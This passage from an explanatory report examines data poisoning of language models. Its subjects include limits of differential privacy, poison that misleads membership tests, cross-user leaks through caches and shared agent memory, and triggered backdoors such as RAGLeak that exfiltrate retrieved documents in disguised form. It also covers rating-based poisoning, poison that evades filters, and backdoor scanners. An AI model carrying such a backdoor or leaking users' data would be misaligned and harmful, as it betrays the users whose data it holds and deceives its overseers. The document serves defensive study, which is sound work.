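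With ε = 3.1, e^ε is about 22, so a test with a 0.1% false-alarm rate can detect at most about 2.2% of members. With ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,980, so the upper bound for the same test is about 298%, which places no limit on the detection rate.

The guarantee holds when other records are poisoned because it covers every pair of datasets, including poisoned ones. The poisoned examples are the same in D and D′, and only the victim's record differs. The attacker can change what the model learns, but can't make the victim's record affect the trained model by more than the limit allows. The same limit applies to anything the attacker later calculates from the model, even if they have all its weights.

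Developers usually achieve this with DP-SGD, a modified training algorithm that caps the size of the weight update each example can cause and adds random noise to every combined update. The cap counteracts poisoning, which works by making the victim's record cause an unusually large update.

Chen and colleagues tested DP-SGD against their mislabelled images, with a privacy budget of about 3.1. The AUC for the same type of classifier fell from 0.930 to 0.533, close to guessing. Accuracy was 73.5%, compared with 84.8% for a clean model trained normally. Regularisation, which penalises large weights, also brought the AUC close to 0.5 and kept accuracy at 80.6%, but it gives no guarantee against a cleverer attack.

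The strength of a differential privacy guarantee depends on both the privacy budget, ε, and the unit of protection. In ordinary DP-SGD, that unit is one training example, so a phone number that appears in ten emails has much weaker protection than one that appears once. The guaranteed budget for k examples is kε, so an ε of 3 becomes 30 for the ten emails. Protecting everything a person contributed requires treating all their examples as a single record.

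### Whether leakage survives private training

Al Mamun and colleagues report that DP-SGD stopped poisoned models from producing the secret, but they also describe a second way to extract it, which they say bypasses differential privacy. The attacker measures the model's loss on many candidate numbers and on slightly altered versions of each. A memorised number should have a much lower loss than its altered versions, even if the model would never write it.

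They tested this on a single nine-digit secret in GPT-2 Small, using the version of the attack in which the attacker controls the training objective. The clean model trained with the least noise had a validation loss of 0.68, where a lower loss means the model predicts ordinary text better.

| Privacy budget ε | Validation loss of the poisoned model | Rank of the secret among the candidates |
|---|---|---|
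| 10 | 4.81 | Top 100 |
| 100 | 4.01 | Top 100 |
| 500 | 3.76 | Top 50 |
| Infinite (noise 0.01) | 3.20 | Top 5 |
| Infinite (noise 0.001) | 1.90 | First |
| Infinite (noise 0.0001) | 0.71 | First |

The secret ranked first only in models with an infinite privacy budget, which puts no limit on what one record can reveal, so these models had no differential privacy to bypass. Budgets of 100 and 500 are finite but equally useless in practice. Even a budget of 100 lets one record change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to e^100, a 44-digit number.

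The top-100 result at ε = 10 isn't evidence of a leak either. The secret scored 0.67 standard deviations below the average for decoys, which made it a worse candidate than a typical wrong number. If the scores followed a bell curve, about three-quarters of the decoys ranked above it. The secret could then be in the top 100 only if there were no more than about 134 candidates, and with so few, a random guess would usually be in the top 100 too.

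The guarantee limits an attacker far more if they have to search every possible number. A random nine-digit secret has a 1 in 10 million chance of being among any 100 guesses. With ε = 10 and the secret in a single training example, the inequality caps the attacker's chance of finding it in 100 guesses at about 0.22%, plus δ. The same cap applies whether the attacker measures loss or asks the model to write the number, because both methods use the same trained model.

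The attack also requires the model's loss for a chosen number, which many users can't look up because they see only a chatbot's written answers. Limiting what a service returns helps but isn't a complete defence. When Wen and colleagues restricted their attacker to the five most likely tokens and their probabilities at each step, detection of members fell from 87.4% to 44.8%.

In the experiment, private training at ε = 10 made the model much worse at predicting text. A developer might be tempted to reduce the noise until the model became useful again, but the training might then protect nothing, even though it would still be called DP-SGD.

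Feng and Tramèr make a stronger case against loose privacy budgets. The budget sets an upper limit on leakage, and developers have sometimes accepted budgets above 8 because they assumed real leakage was far below that limit. In tests on image classifiers, a tampered base model brought the measured leakage close to the limit without exceeding it. A developer who doesn't trust the base model should therefore choose a budget that would be acceptable even if an attacker could exploit all of it.

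### Poison that misleads membership tests

Poisoning can also make membership tests give the wrong answer. This matters when people use the tests as evidence, for example in a copyright dispute over whether a company trained a model on a certain book. In *What Really is a Member?*, Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025) consider an author who plants text that makes an honest company's model appear to have learned from the author's work.

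These tests use loose definitions of membership, because training on a close paraphrase can reveal as much as training on the original. Under one definition, a text counts as a member if it shares a run of seven tokens with a passage in the training data. Such definitions don't match what the tests measure. An attacker can write text that falls just outside the definition but affects the model much as the target would, or text that barely satisfies the definition and leaves almost no trace of the target in the model.

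The researchers fine-tuned the version of Pythia with 6.9 billion weights on 100,000 ordinary passages and 500 records containing personal details. They substituted one poisoned passage for each member they wanted to hide and ten for each non-member they wanted to make look like a member. The AUC of the best membership test fell from 0.647 on clean data to 0.089 after poisoning, which means the test usually ranked non-members above members. Results were similar for the versions with 2.7 and 12 billion weights. The researchers did not test poisoning during pretraining.

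The best test on clean data was also the most badly misled, and Mangaokar and colleagues prove that this is no accident. If A is a test's total advantage over guessing on clean data and A′ is its advantage after poisoning, then

A + A′ ≤ δ*,

where δ* measures how imperfectly the poison imitates the text it stands in for. This δ* is unrelated to the δ in differential privacy. If the imitation is perfect, δ* is zero and A′ can be no higher than −A, so every gain in accuracy on clean data makes the test at least as wrong under attack. Someone who knew that all the data had been manipulated in this way could simply reverse the answers, and an AUC of 0.089 would become 0.911. A judge or auditor who sees only the finished model has no way of knowing whether to do that.

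## When one user's data reaches another user

A chatbot can leak its own users' data. Someone who has never published anything online may type a medical question into a chatbot, and a stranger may later read it there. Poisoning is one possible cause, but the data could also have leaked through documents or notes that the system looks up while answering, or through a fault in ordinary software.

| Channel | Where the other user's data sits | What poisoning can add |
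|---|---|---|
| Shared weights | In the trained model | Makes memorised text easier to get out |
| Shared documents or memory | In a database that the system searches | Trains the model to reveal what it retrieves |
| Software fault | In a database or cache | Nothing |

### A leak without poisoning

In March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw titles from other people's chat histories. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traces the leak to a bug in an open-source library, not to the model. The library connected the company's servers to a cache, a store of recently used data.

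The servers shared a pool of connections to this cache and reused each connection after a request finished. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before reading the reply, the reply stayed in the connection. The next request to use that connection could receive data meant for another user. Usually this caused an error, but sometimes the leftover data was of the type the server expected, so the server displayed it. The problem surfaced when OpenAI made a change that caused many more cancellations.

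The same bug may have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. These included names, addresses and the last four digits of card numbers, but no full card numbers. OpenAI patched the library and added checks that data from the cache belongs to the user requesting it. Retraining the model would not have fixed the leak, because the data came from the cache rather than the model's weights.

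Services that store memories for AI agents can have similar faults. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a service whose rules barred agents with low privileges from reading other groups' records. But when an agent requested a record by its identifier, the software checked only that the record belonged to the same customer organisation. After a fix on 31 May 2026, 36 repeat attempts to read records this way all failed.

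### Recovering other contributors' questions

In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) tested whether one contributor to a crowdsourced dataset could recover what the others had written. Developers do train on such data. For example, the open chatbot Vicuna was trained on conversations that people had shared through the website ShareGPT.

The attacker submits some examples, waits for the developer to fine-tune and release the model, and then queries it. They see only the text the model generates, not its probabilities, and they don't know which base model the developer used. They need to know only the general subject of the dataset, whereas the attacks on card numbers and social security numbers mostly relied on knowing the words around the secret.

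Fine-tuning on questions and answers can make a model memorise the questions too, but they are hard to extract because the model normally responds with answers. An attacker can therefore add poisoned examples, each of which pairs a request for a question on some topic with a question that the attacker has also contributed in the ordinary way. These examples train the model to write questions like those in its training data. After release, the attacker asks for questions on hundreds of topics, including many that the poison did not cover. The poison probably works mainly by giving access to text that the model has already memorised, whereas the contradicted records and decoys increase memorisation itself.

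Furukawa and Oprea fine-tuned four open models on 5,040 examples from each of two public datasets. They then measured the share of other people's questions that each model reproduced word for word or with small changes, such as a different verb tense.

| Model | Mathematics: no poison → 50 poisoned examples | Mathematics and programming: no poison → 50 poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 1.84% → 4.55% | 1.19% → 0.84% |
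| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 2.31% → 2.79% | 1.90% → 5.85% |
| Mistral Nemo, 12 billion | 1.85% → 3.15% | 1.21% → 5.97% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 2.38% → 8.84% | 1.84% → 2.28% |

The percentages exclude the attacker's own questions, which leaves about 4,990 of the 5,040. For the larger Qwen model, the rise from 2.38% to 8.84% is therefore an increase from about 119 recovered questions to about 441. For Llama on the mixed dataset, the rise from 1.90% to 5.85% is an increase from about 95 to about 292. Before fine-tuning, the same Qwen model reproduced 0.04% of the questions and the Llama model reproduced none, so the recovered questions were not just common exercises that any model would write.

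Furukawa and Oprea highlight these two results, but the results in the table vary a lot. Recovery rose almost fivefold for Mistral on the mixed dataset and fell slightly for the smaller Qwen model. The count of 50 poisoned examples excludes the 50 ordinary examples that the attacker also contributed. Together, these made up about 2% of the training data.

Adding clean data did not weaken the attack. With 100 poisoned examples, the attacker recovered 6.8% of the questions from the smaller Qwen model when the mathematics dataset had 2,500 examples and 7.5% when it had 10,000, so the number of exposed questions roughly quadrupled. The attacker also recovered more questions by collecting more answers. Normally, the attacker collected an average of 100 answers per topic, or tens of thousands in all, and recovered 6.48% of the questions from this model. Collecting ten times as many raised that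 to 19.31%, or about 950 questions.

A real attacker, however, would have a few hundred genuine questions mixed in with thousands of plausible invented ones, and no sure way to tell them apart. The researchers could identify the genuine questions because they had the training data. This matters less to somebody who wants to copy the model, since invented questions are useful for that too. But when Furukawa and Oprea trained copies on recovered questions and the model's answers, poisoning made the copies only slightly better.

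#### What the result depends on

In the main experiments, the developer trained the model to predict the questions as well as the answers. Many developers compute the loss only on the answers, and doing so removed most of the poison's effect. With 100 poisoned examples, the share of questions recovered from Llama on the mixed dataset fell from 6.07% to 0.77%. The share without poison was 0.61%, so the poison exposed only about eight more questions. Furukawa and Oprea tested answer-only loss on two models and two datasets. Poisoning slightly increased word-for-word recovery in three of the four combinations, and it increased the recovery of questions with the same meaning in all four.

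The attacker also wrote both the prompt and the reply in each poisoned example. An ordinary chatbot user can write only the prompts, while the provider's model writes the replies. When the researchers imposed this restriction, 100 poisoned examples raised recovery on mathematics for the larger Qwen model from 2.38% to 3.49%, compared with 8.44% for the unrestricted attack. For Llama on the mixed dataset, recovery rose from 1.90% to 2.14%. The results under this restriction are the relevant ones for a service that trains on its users' chats.

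The result is also limited because the researchers measured recovery of public mathematics and programming problems, not private conversations or personal files. An attacker can request a question about trigonometry but has no obvious way to request one from a particular person. On a third dataset, which combined general and financial questions, poisoning increased recovery from Llama and Mistral but reduced it from both Qwen models. Those questions averaged 12 tokens, closer to what people type into a chatbot than the 170-token problems in the mixed dataset. Their short length also makes it harder to tell whether a model memorised a question or produced a similar one.

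The attack could still expose private details, because people include them in their questions and a model trained on those questions could reproduce them. The experiment shows that poisoning can make this more likely, but the rate for personal details could be higher or lower than the rate in the experiment.

#### Filters that missed the poison

Furukawa and Oprea ran four filters on a mixture of 100 poisoned and 5,040 ordinary mathematics examples. Three were programs that look for unusual text, and the fourth was a language model that classified each example as suitable or unsuitable for training. A program that examined only the responses did best, with an F1 score of 0.378. It caught 39 of the poisoned examples, but 63% of the examples it flagged were ordinary. Because 50 poisoned examples often worked about as well as 100, removing 39 of the 100 might not have weakened the attack much.

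The language model did worse than chance. Of the examples it rejected, 1.7% were poisoned, compared with about 1.9% expected from a random selection. This isn't surprising, since a request for an algebra problem followed by an algebra problem looks suitable for a mathematics dataset.

Counting repeated requests would have been a much simpler check and might have exposed the poisoned examples. The 100 examples covered five topics with 20 questions each, so they appear to have contained only five different requests, each repeated 20 times. The researchers removed duplicates before running the three programs that look for unusual text, which eliminated the repetition. An attacker who knew about this check could vary the wording, and the experiment doesn't show how much that would weaken the attack.

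### Shared documents and memories

Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds relevant passages in a collection of documents and the language model uses them to write its reply. If users share one collection, a search for one user can return another's documents. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments with invented users in which this happened. Splitting the collection by user, filtering entries by owner, and checking who owned the search results each stopped the leak.

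It is harder to decide who owns the notes an agent makes for itself. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the example of an agent that serves a research group. The agent learns one scientist's preferred methods and saves them in shared notes. When a colleague asks about the group's activities, the agent may summarise these notes and reveal unpublished work. This can happen without an attack, while the software works as its designers intended.

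#### A model trained to reveal what it reads

A poisoned model can leak documents from such a system. In *RAGLeak*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) simulated a supplier who poisons a model and publishes it for others to use with their own documents. When a question contains a trigger, the model outputs the retrieved documents in a disguised form, which the attacker decodes. It answers other questions normally. The supplier does not need access to the database, because the victim connects the model to it.

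The researchers poisoned 40% of the fine-tuning data for three open models with about 3 billion weights. They counted an attack as successful if the decoded text overlapped closely enough with the retrieved documents.

| Document collection | Success without poisoning | Success with poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Medical conversations | 0–1% | 91–100% |
| Company emails | 0% | 58–73% |
| Computer code | 40–44% | 86–88% |

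The unpoisoned models scored so highly on code because a normal answer to a programming question often resembles the code that the search returned. The backdoor therefore raised scores on code by only 43 to 46 percentage points.

A program that compared outputs with the retrieved documents blocked all open copying but none of the disguised copying. Two other detectors reduced the attack's success rate by at most ten percentage points. After further fine-tuning on clean data, the success rate was still at least 89% for the medical conversations and between 54% and 86% for the other collections.

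The attacker still has to be able to query the victim's system. If the search returns only documents the person asking may already read, the backdoor reveals nothing new. The backdoor is dangerous when the model reads documents its users should not see, for example if a customer-service bot consults other customers' cases. *RAGLeak* did not test the full range of access controls, so its success rates apply to systems where the search has already returned something private.

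#### Harmless notes that mislead other users

Shared memory can also carry errors from one user to another. In an example from *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a user of a hospital database asks how many patients there were last year and explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent saves this definition. When a colleague asks the same question, meaning the calendar year, the agent applies the first user's definition without mentioning it and gives the wrong number.

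The researchers wrote conventions like this one, each harmless for the user who introduced it, and paired them with related tasks for other users. They used agents based on GPT-4o and kept only tasks that the agent completed correctly without the shared note. The notes changed the result in 57% to 71% of runs, depending on the dataset. These figures are weak evidence of how often such errors happen in an office, because the researchers chose notes that could mislead and tasks that the notes could affect.

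Having a language model clean each note before saving it cut the rate from 57% to 6% for an agent in a messaging workspace, but only from 71% to 33% for one of the hospital databases. The hospital agent also saves program code, and a rule can survive in that code after the cleaner has removed it from the text. Yang, Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which an attacker used ordinary questions to plant harmful entries in a shared memory. That attack doesn't change the model's weights, so it isn't data poisoning under the narrower definition.

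Confidential facts can spread in the same way. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers plant invented private facts in an agent's working files, such as a half-completed loan application, and check whether any reach another user's memory. The invented users differ in what they consider private, based on real survey answers, so an agent can't pass by applying one list of forbidden topics to everyone. *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) studies the related problem of agents misusing one user's account while working for another.

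### Weakened judgement about private information

When several people share an agent and no software rule separates their data, the model has to judge what it may tell each of them. Fine-tuning can damage that judgement. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) created 3,000 requests to an office assistant and wrote two equally effective replies to each. The assistant freely used any information it could reach, such as old emails, in one reply, and stayed within the request or asked first in the other. Neither set of replies contained an obvious breach of privacy.

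They then tested six models on 493 unrelated scenarios. In one, a bank manager asks for help with his son's school project on savings, and the agent finds a customer's balance in the manager's notes. The model has to say whether it may include the balance in a message to the son. The table shows how often each model correctly refused.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Trained to use information freely | Trained to hold back |
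|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91.1% | 5.6% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 95.5% | 50.5% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.3% | 11.9% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 84.2% | 1.6% | 82.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.5% | 39.6% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion weights | 72.4% | 24.6% | 62.0% |

Goel and colleagues call the change in the last group negligible, but three of the six models lost between 10 and 16 points. Some of the damage may therefore come from fine-tuning in general. The difference between the two kinds of training is still large for every model.

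The test may exaggerate the loss of judgement, because the right answer to every yes-or-no question is no, so a model that had only become more inclined to say yes would also fail. In a second test, models wrote messages with access to stored information about the user and had to leave out whatever didn't belong. Their accuracy fell by 15% on average, a much smaller drop that still points to real harm.

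Ordinary datasets had weaker effects. Training on conversations about emotional experiences lowered GPT-4o mini's and GPT-4.1 mini's scores on the first test by 20% to 24% of their starting values. Customer-support conversations lowered them by 17% to 19%, and school mathematics hardly changed them. Scores on a test of harmful requests changed by at most 2% after training on either kind of conversation, so a developer who ran only that test would have missed the problem.

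This leakage can happen without an attacker, but an attacker could exploit it. The researchers trained models to use information freely only when a trigger was present. These models protected private information normally without the trigger but leaked more with it. The poisoned examples would be hard to spot because each one shows an assistant being helpful. The number an attacker would need is unknown. When the researchers mixed the free-use examples with an equal number of cautious ones, GPT-4o mini's score still fell by 65%, but they didn't test smaller shares of free-use examples.

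### Ratings that change everyone's answers

Training on users' conversations also lets one user influence what all the others read. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested an attacker with an ordinary account who could only write prompts and rate the replies. They note that providers periodically update their models on such ratings, and cite OpenAI's account of a 2025 update that made GPT-4o sycophantic.

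A rating can reinforce only what the model has already written, so the attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then approves the response if it chooses the false one. Training on the rating makes the false statement more probable, and some of this effect carries over to ordinary questions on the same subject.

The researchers simulated 2,000 ratings, 200 of them from an attacker, and trained an open model with 7 billion weights on them. The attacker's ratings favored responses that treated an invented animal as real. The researchers tested the model by giving it a choice between a false description of the animal and a statement that it didn't exist. Before training, the model picked the false description 5% of the time. After training, it did so 51% of the time, or 65% if the attacker had included the target question in the prompts.

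When the researchers asked what the animal was without listing possible answers, the model went back to its original answer. Even when 5,000 of 10,000 ratings were hostile, only 16% of replies contained the false claim. False financial news also appeared in open answers only when there were many hostile ratings. The attack worked much better on code, where 200 hostile ratings led the model to include a security flaw chosen by the attacker in 60% of its programs. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to shift a model towards something it can already do than to teach it a new fact.

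As in other poisoning experiments, the number of hostile examples mattered more than their share. In the multiple-choice test on financial news, the model chose the false headline 34% of the time before the attack and 73% of the time after it. The attack added 100 hostile ratings, few enough for one determined person to submit, to 10,000 ordinary ones.

The effect also depended on the training method. The main experiments used a method that learns from separate approvals and disapprovals. With DPO, which learns from pairs of answers, the effect was about 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open-ended ones. This is far weaker than the main result, though the researchers call it comparable. They used simulated ratings and small open models, so they could not test any checks that commercial providers apply before training.

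### Tracing a leak to its cause

When a chatbot appears to reveal a stranger's data, an investigator first has to confirm that the data is real, because language models can generate convincing but false names and medical histories. The age of the data can then help identify its source. A chat title from a few minutes ago is too recent to have come from training, but it could easily have come from a cache. If the leak stops when the operator disconnects the model from its documents and saved memories, the data was probably stored in one of them. If a copy of the model still produces the text without any of these connections, the text probably came from the weights.

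Even then, poisoning is not the only explanation. In the experiments by Furukawa and Oprea, unpoisoned models already reproduced dozens of other people's questions. To confirm poisoning, an investigator would have to find planted examples in the training data and, as with planted bias, compare the model with one trained without them, which normally only the provider could do.

Users also can't see the choices that determine how exposed they are. If a provider says only that it trains on conversations, users still don't know, for example, whether the model is trained to predict their own words or whether ratings from new accounts count as much as others. Differential privacy could limit the leakage if it covered all of a user's data together rather than each message separately.

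## What tests and defences can catch

A developer can act against poisoning when choosing data sources, filtering examples or training the model, and both before and after release. Each defence reacts only to what it measures. For instance, a filter checks the text of a training example, and a release test checks answers to questions that somebody thought to ask.

| Defence | What it limits or reveals best | What it tends to miss |
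|---|---|---|
| Control of sources | All four harms, if the attacker is an outsider | Poison from a trusted supplier |
| Filtering of examples | Gibberish, openly harmful answers, personal details | Slanted or false examples that look ordinary |
| Changes to training | Leaks of training data, lost refusals | False facts, slant, planted actions |
| Tests before release | General loss of accuracy, refusals lost on all inputs | Obscure subjects, small slants, unknown triggers, leaks that nobody tries to extract |
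| Monitoring in use | Dangerous actions, private text in outputs | Believable false answers, slant spread over many answers |

Controlling sources works against all four harms because it doesn't require anyone to recognise the poison. Cryptographic fingerprints, for example, reveal any change to a file, whatever its purpose. But they can't protect an open crawl, and developers may unknowingly trust a paid annotator who is poisoning the data. Hu and colleagues argue that developers should treat the provenance of the pretraining corpus, the record of where each part came from, as part of an agent's security. They think their poisoned technical documents are harder to filter out than the fake conversations.

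Some changes to training, such as differential privacy, limit how much each document can influence the model. Differential privacy reduces leaks but does little against poisoning, because its guarantee weakens as the number of poisoned documents grows. The privacy budget for 250 documents is 250 times the budget for one. Other training methods try to remove backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites one, targeted latent adversarial training, that improved removal in the tested models without knowledge of the trigger.

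### What a filter leaves behind

Suppose a filter catches 90% of poisoned documents and flags 0.1% of clean ones. In a corpus of 250 poisoned documents and 100 million clean ones, it will flag 225 poisoned documents and 100,000 clean ones, and miss 25 poisoned ones. Only about one in 445 flagged documents is poisoned. Checking all the flagged documents by hand, at a minute each, would take about 1,670 hours.

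But the developer can delete everything the filter flags without checking it, which removes only 0.1% of the clean text. The 25 poisoned documents that remain are far fewer than the 100 that failed to plant the gibberish backdoor at any model size. False alarms are a much smaller problem for a pretraining filter than for a test used to accuse a supplier or block a doctor's question.

This only works if the attacker planted no more than the filter can handle. Had they planted 2,500 documents, 250 would have got through.

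Deleting flagged text can also do harm if the false alarms cluster on one subject. In the invented drug example, 20% of the text about the drug was false. If a filter that flags unusual medical claims removed half of the accurate text and only a tenth of the false text, the false share would rise to 31%.

### When every example looks harmless

As with slanted political answers, training adds up small effects that a filter that checks one example at a time can't detect. Suppose a certain word appears in 1.2% of answers from a pro-British model and in 1% of ordinary answers. One answer containing the word is almost no evidence that it came from the pro-British model. In 50,000 answers, however, the word appears about 600 times instead of 500, and that difference is more than four times the variation expected by chance. Many such small differences in the same direction can shift a model even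 though no single example looks suspicious enough to delete.

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) showed in *Phantom Transfer* that poisoned data can still influence a model after filtering. They instructed one model to admire a target (Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom) while writing short answers to general questions, then removed every answer that seemed to refer to the target. The remaining answers, such as a temperature conversion, looked like a dataset for making a model concise. Other models fine-tuned on them became concise and also began to name the target when asked about their favourite leader, country or religion.

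The attack is related to subliminal learning, the effect behind the German-speaking models in *Homeopathic Learning*. Subliminal learning normally fails when the model that generates the data and the model trained on it come from different families. In this attack, the preference passed from Google's Gemma 3 to GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini and OLMo 2. It also passed to newer models, but the strength varied widely, with Gemma 4 naming Reagan in 6% of answers and Qwen3 in 96%. Models trained on clean versions of the same data named him in close to 0% of answers.

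The researchers tried 11 data-level defences, including a baseline that removed 10% of the examples at random. The table shows the main six. Its last column is the average for the four targets in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 Mini.

| Defence | Poisoned examples caught | Answers naming the target afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% | – | 58% |
| Unusual word counts, attack unknown | 4–5% | 59% |
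| Unusual word counts, clean version available | 4–5% | 60% |
| Language-model judge, attack unknown | 0–1% | 57% |
| Language-model judge, told the target and method | 1–6% | 51% |
| Another model paraphrases every answer | – | 36% |

The word-count filter flagged 3.6% of clean examples, so it did hardly better than chance. The judge that knew the target and method removed a few answers that sounded slightly British, including one that mentioned "bin liners". However, both kinds of filter caught every example of an older backdoor attack that relied on an odd inserted word.

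Draganov and colleagues call the reductions from their strongest defences marginal. This understates the effect of paraphrasing, which weakened the attack but did not stop it. In GPT-4.1 Mini, paraphrasing cut answers naming Reagan from 78% to 24%, though answers naming the UK rose from 36% to 52%. Each figure comes from about 50 questions, so single results are noisy, but the average fell too far to ignore.

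The other five defences also failed to stop it consistently. Four converted the text into vectors and looked for unusual examples. The fifth was a classifier trained on labelled poison from the same four targets, an advantage no real defender would have. In GPT-4.1 Mini, it eliminated the preference for Stalin but left the other three preferences between 34% and 56%. It sorted examples into five groups and was right only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

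A classifier that scores 30% might still be useful for judging a dataset as a whole. Over 2,000 examples, a ten-point advantage over guessing would be overwhelming evidence that something is wrong with the dataset, even if nobody could tell which examples to delete. It would then be sensible to reject the whole supplier. However, a suitable classifier is hard to train without samples of the poison.

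The attack needs a large share of the data to be poisoned. In the main experiments, every example was poisoned. When poisoned and clean examples were mixed, the attack's strength depended on the proportion poisoned rather than the number, and 2,000 poisoned examples mixed with 3,000 clean ones worked about as well as 4,000 mixed with 6,000. Mixing data from several independent suppliers should therefore weaken the attack, although dilution does little against an ordinary trigger.

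### Poison that survives selection for quality

Developers often score training examples for quality and keep only the best. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this removes poisoned examples that weaken a model's refusals. The researchers mixed 100 poisoned examples with 1,900 clean ones, applied a quality filter called DataMan, and fine-tuned three chat models on what remained.

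Quality selection worked well against 100 openly harmful examples. Removing the lowest-scoring 30% of the data eliminated 94 of them, and removing 90% eliminated them all. Quality selection failed against examples that the researchers had rewritten to score highly while still weakening the model's refusals. When the filter discarded 90% of the data, at least 91 of these were among the 200 examples left, which raised the poisoned share from 5% to about 45%.

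The harm rose with it. A language model scored the fine-tuned models' answers to 330 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5.

| Model | Before selection: clean, poisoned | After 90% removed: clean, poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 2.25, 2.55 | 1.65, 3.30 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion weights | 2.74, 3.94 | 1.73, 4.01 |
| Qwen2, 7 billion weights | 2.20, 3.42 | 1.69, 3.43 |

For Llama 2, the poison added 0.30 points before data selection and 1.65 points after it. A developer who selected data more strictly to make it safer would have made the attack much more effective.

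Examples rewritten from harmless ones were a weaker threat. Most of them also survived the filter, but after it removed 90% of the data, they raised the scores of the two Llama models by only about 0.6 points and didn't raise Qwen2's. Adding more clean data reduced the harm from the stronger poison, even when the filter later discarded most of that data. Defenders should therefore measure safety separately from quality and check what share of the surviving data each contributor supplied.

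### A response that never appears in the data

Searching a corpus for the harmful output can completely fail to detect poisoning, because the output may not be there. In *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025), neither the planted prompt nor its response appeared in the training data. The poisoned texts were different sequences, chosen because training on them adjusts the weights in nearly the same direction as training on the planted prompt and response would.

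The researchers pretrained models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion weights on data in which less than 0.005% of the tokens were poisoned. Given the secret prompt, the poisoned models ranked tokens of the secret response among their 20 most likely next tokens far more often than would be expected by chance. A random token has about a 0.04% chance of being in the top 20, and the probability of chance alone producing the largest model's matches was about 10⁻⁵⁵. Scores on standard benchmarks did not noticeably change.

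The experiment demonstrated ownership marking, in which a publisher plants such a pair in its own dataset and later checks whether someone's model has learned it. It is some way from a working attack, because the response was a string of random tokens and appearing in a model's top 20 predictions is easier than being generated.

The poisoned texts were also barely readable, and a ready-made quality classifier rated all of them as low quality. This crude filter caught poison that no search for the secret could have found. The examples that Li and colleagues rewrote passed a quality filter but still contained harmful content in some form. Developers therefore have good reason to run several filters that test for different things. But in Furukawa and Oprea's crowdsourcing experiment, the best of four filters found only 39 of 100 poisoned examples.

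### Moving second

Attackers have to choose their poison first, without knowing which filters the developer will run, how much clean data will surround it, or how the developer will train the model afterwards. The developer can keep the data and scan it again later with a better filter. One confirmed poisoned document can also help the developer find others with the same author, account, website or date.

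Removing poisoned documents from the training data doesn't repair a model that has already learned from them. The developer has to retrain from scratch or from a checkpoint saved before the model was trained on them. Retraining is cheap for most fine-tuned models but extremely expensive for a large pretrained one. It also depends on good records. Somebody who downloaded a model without its training data can replace the model but can't trace the poison.

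A developer gains less from moving second when it updates a model often, because the attacker can query each release, see what got through and change the next batch of poisoned data. An attacker running a thumbs-down campaign against a chatbot gets this kind of feedback, unlike one who plants a comment for a yearly crawl.

### Looking for backdoors in a finished model

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner for auditors who have only the model. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned training data especially well, so the scanner gets a model to reproduce fragments of its training data, picks out recurring strings, and tests each one as a possible trigger. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its next words unusually predictable. The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because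 partial or corrupted versions often work too.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed output, and flagged none of 13 clean models. Thirteen is a small sample, and a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still flag none of 13 about one time in 18. Microsoft says the scanner needs access to the model's weights, works best when the backdoor's output is fixed, and may miss other backdoors. The company recommends using it alongside other defences.

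A backdoor that depends on a topic may rarely show up in sampled text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) drew 512 unprompted passages from a model with a planted obsession, and only one passage was related to the obsession. That passage stood out clearly when the researchers compared the model's internal signals with those of a second model.

#### Comparing a model with its earlier version

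If the auditor also has the model from before fine-tuning, they can ask what changed. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, used this approach on the kind of poisoning studied in *PoisonForge*, which has no trigger and affects one task. Their method goes through 141 tasks and measures how differently the two models predict the next token. If p and q are the two models' predictions and m is their average, the difference is

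D = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m),

where KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. D is zero when the predictions are identical. The method then takes the three tasks with the largest average difference, collects 90 answers from the new model and the same number from the old one, and looks for wording that recurs in at least 60% of the new answers and none of the old.

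This method identified the attacked task in 56 of 108 poisoned versions of Llama 3.1. It did much better on attacks that worked, finding 45 of the 53 in which the planted content appeared in at least 60% of answers. It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models.

Checking more tasks made the audit far less accurate. When Sun and colleagues searched for recurring wording on all 141 tasks, they flagged 21 of the 30 clean models and identified the right task for only 16 of the 108 poisoned ones. Ordinary fine-tuning also gives a model new habits, such as writing "make sure" in most summaries of a conversation, and a wider search finds more of them. But narrowing the search risks leaving out the attacked task. When that task was left off the list of 141, the method classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean.

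The method is suited to detecting a planted brand name or slogan. It would probably miss hostility to a politician expressed in varied words, or a false dose that appears only when a user asks about a particular drug. Bias tests that compare average tone could detect the hostility, but they need thousands of answers per target.

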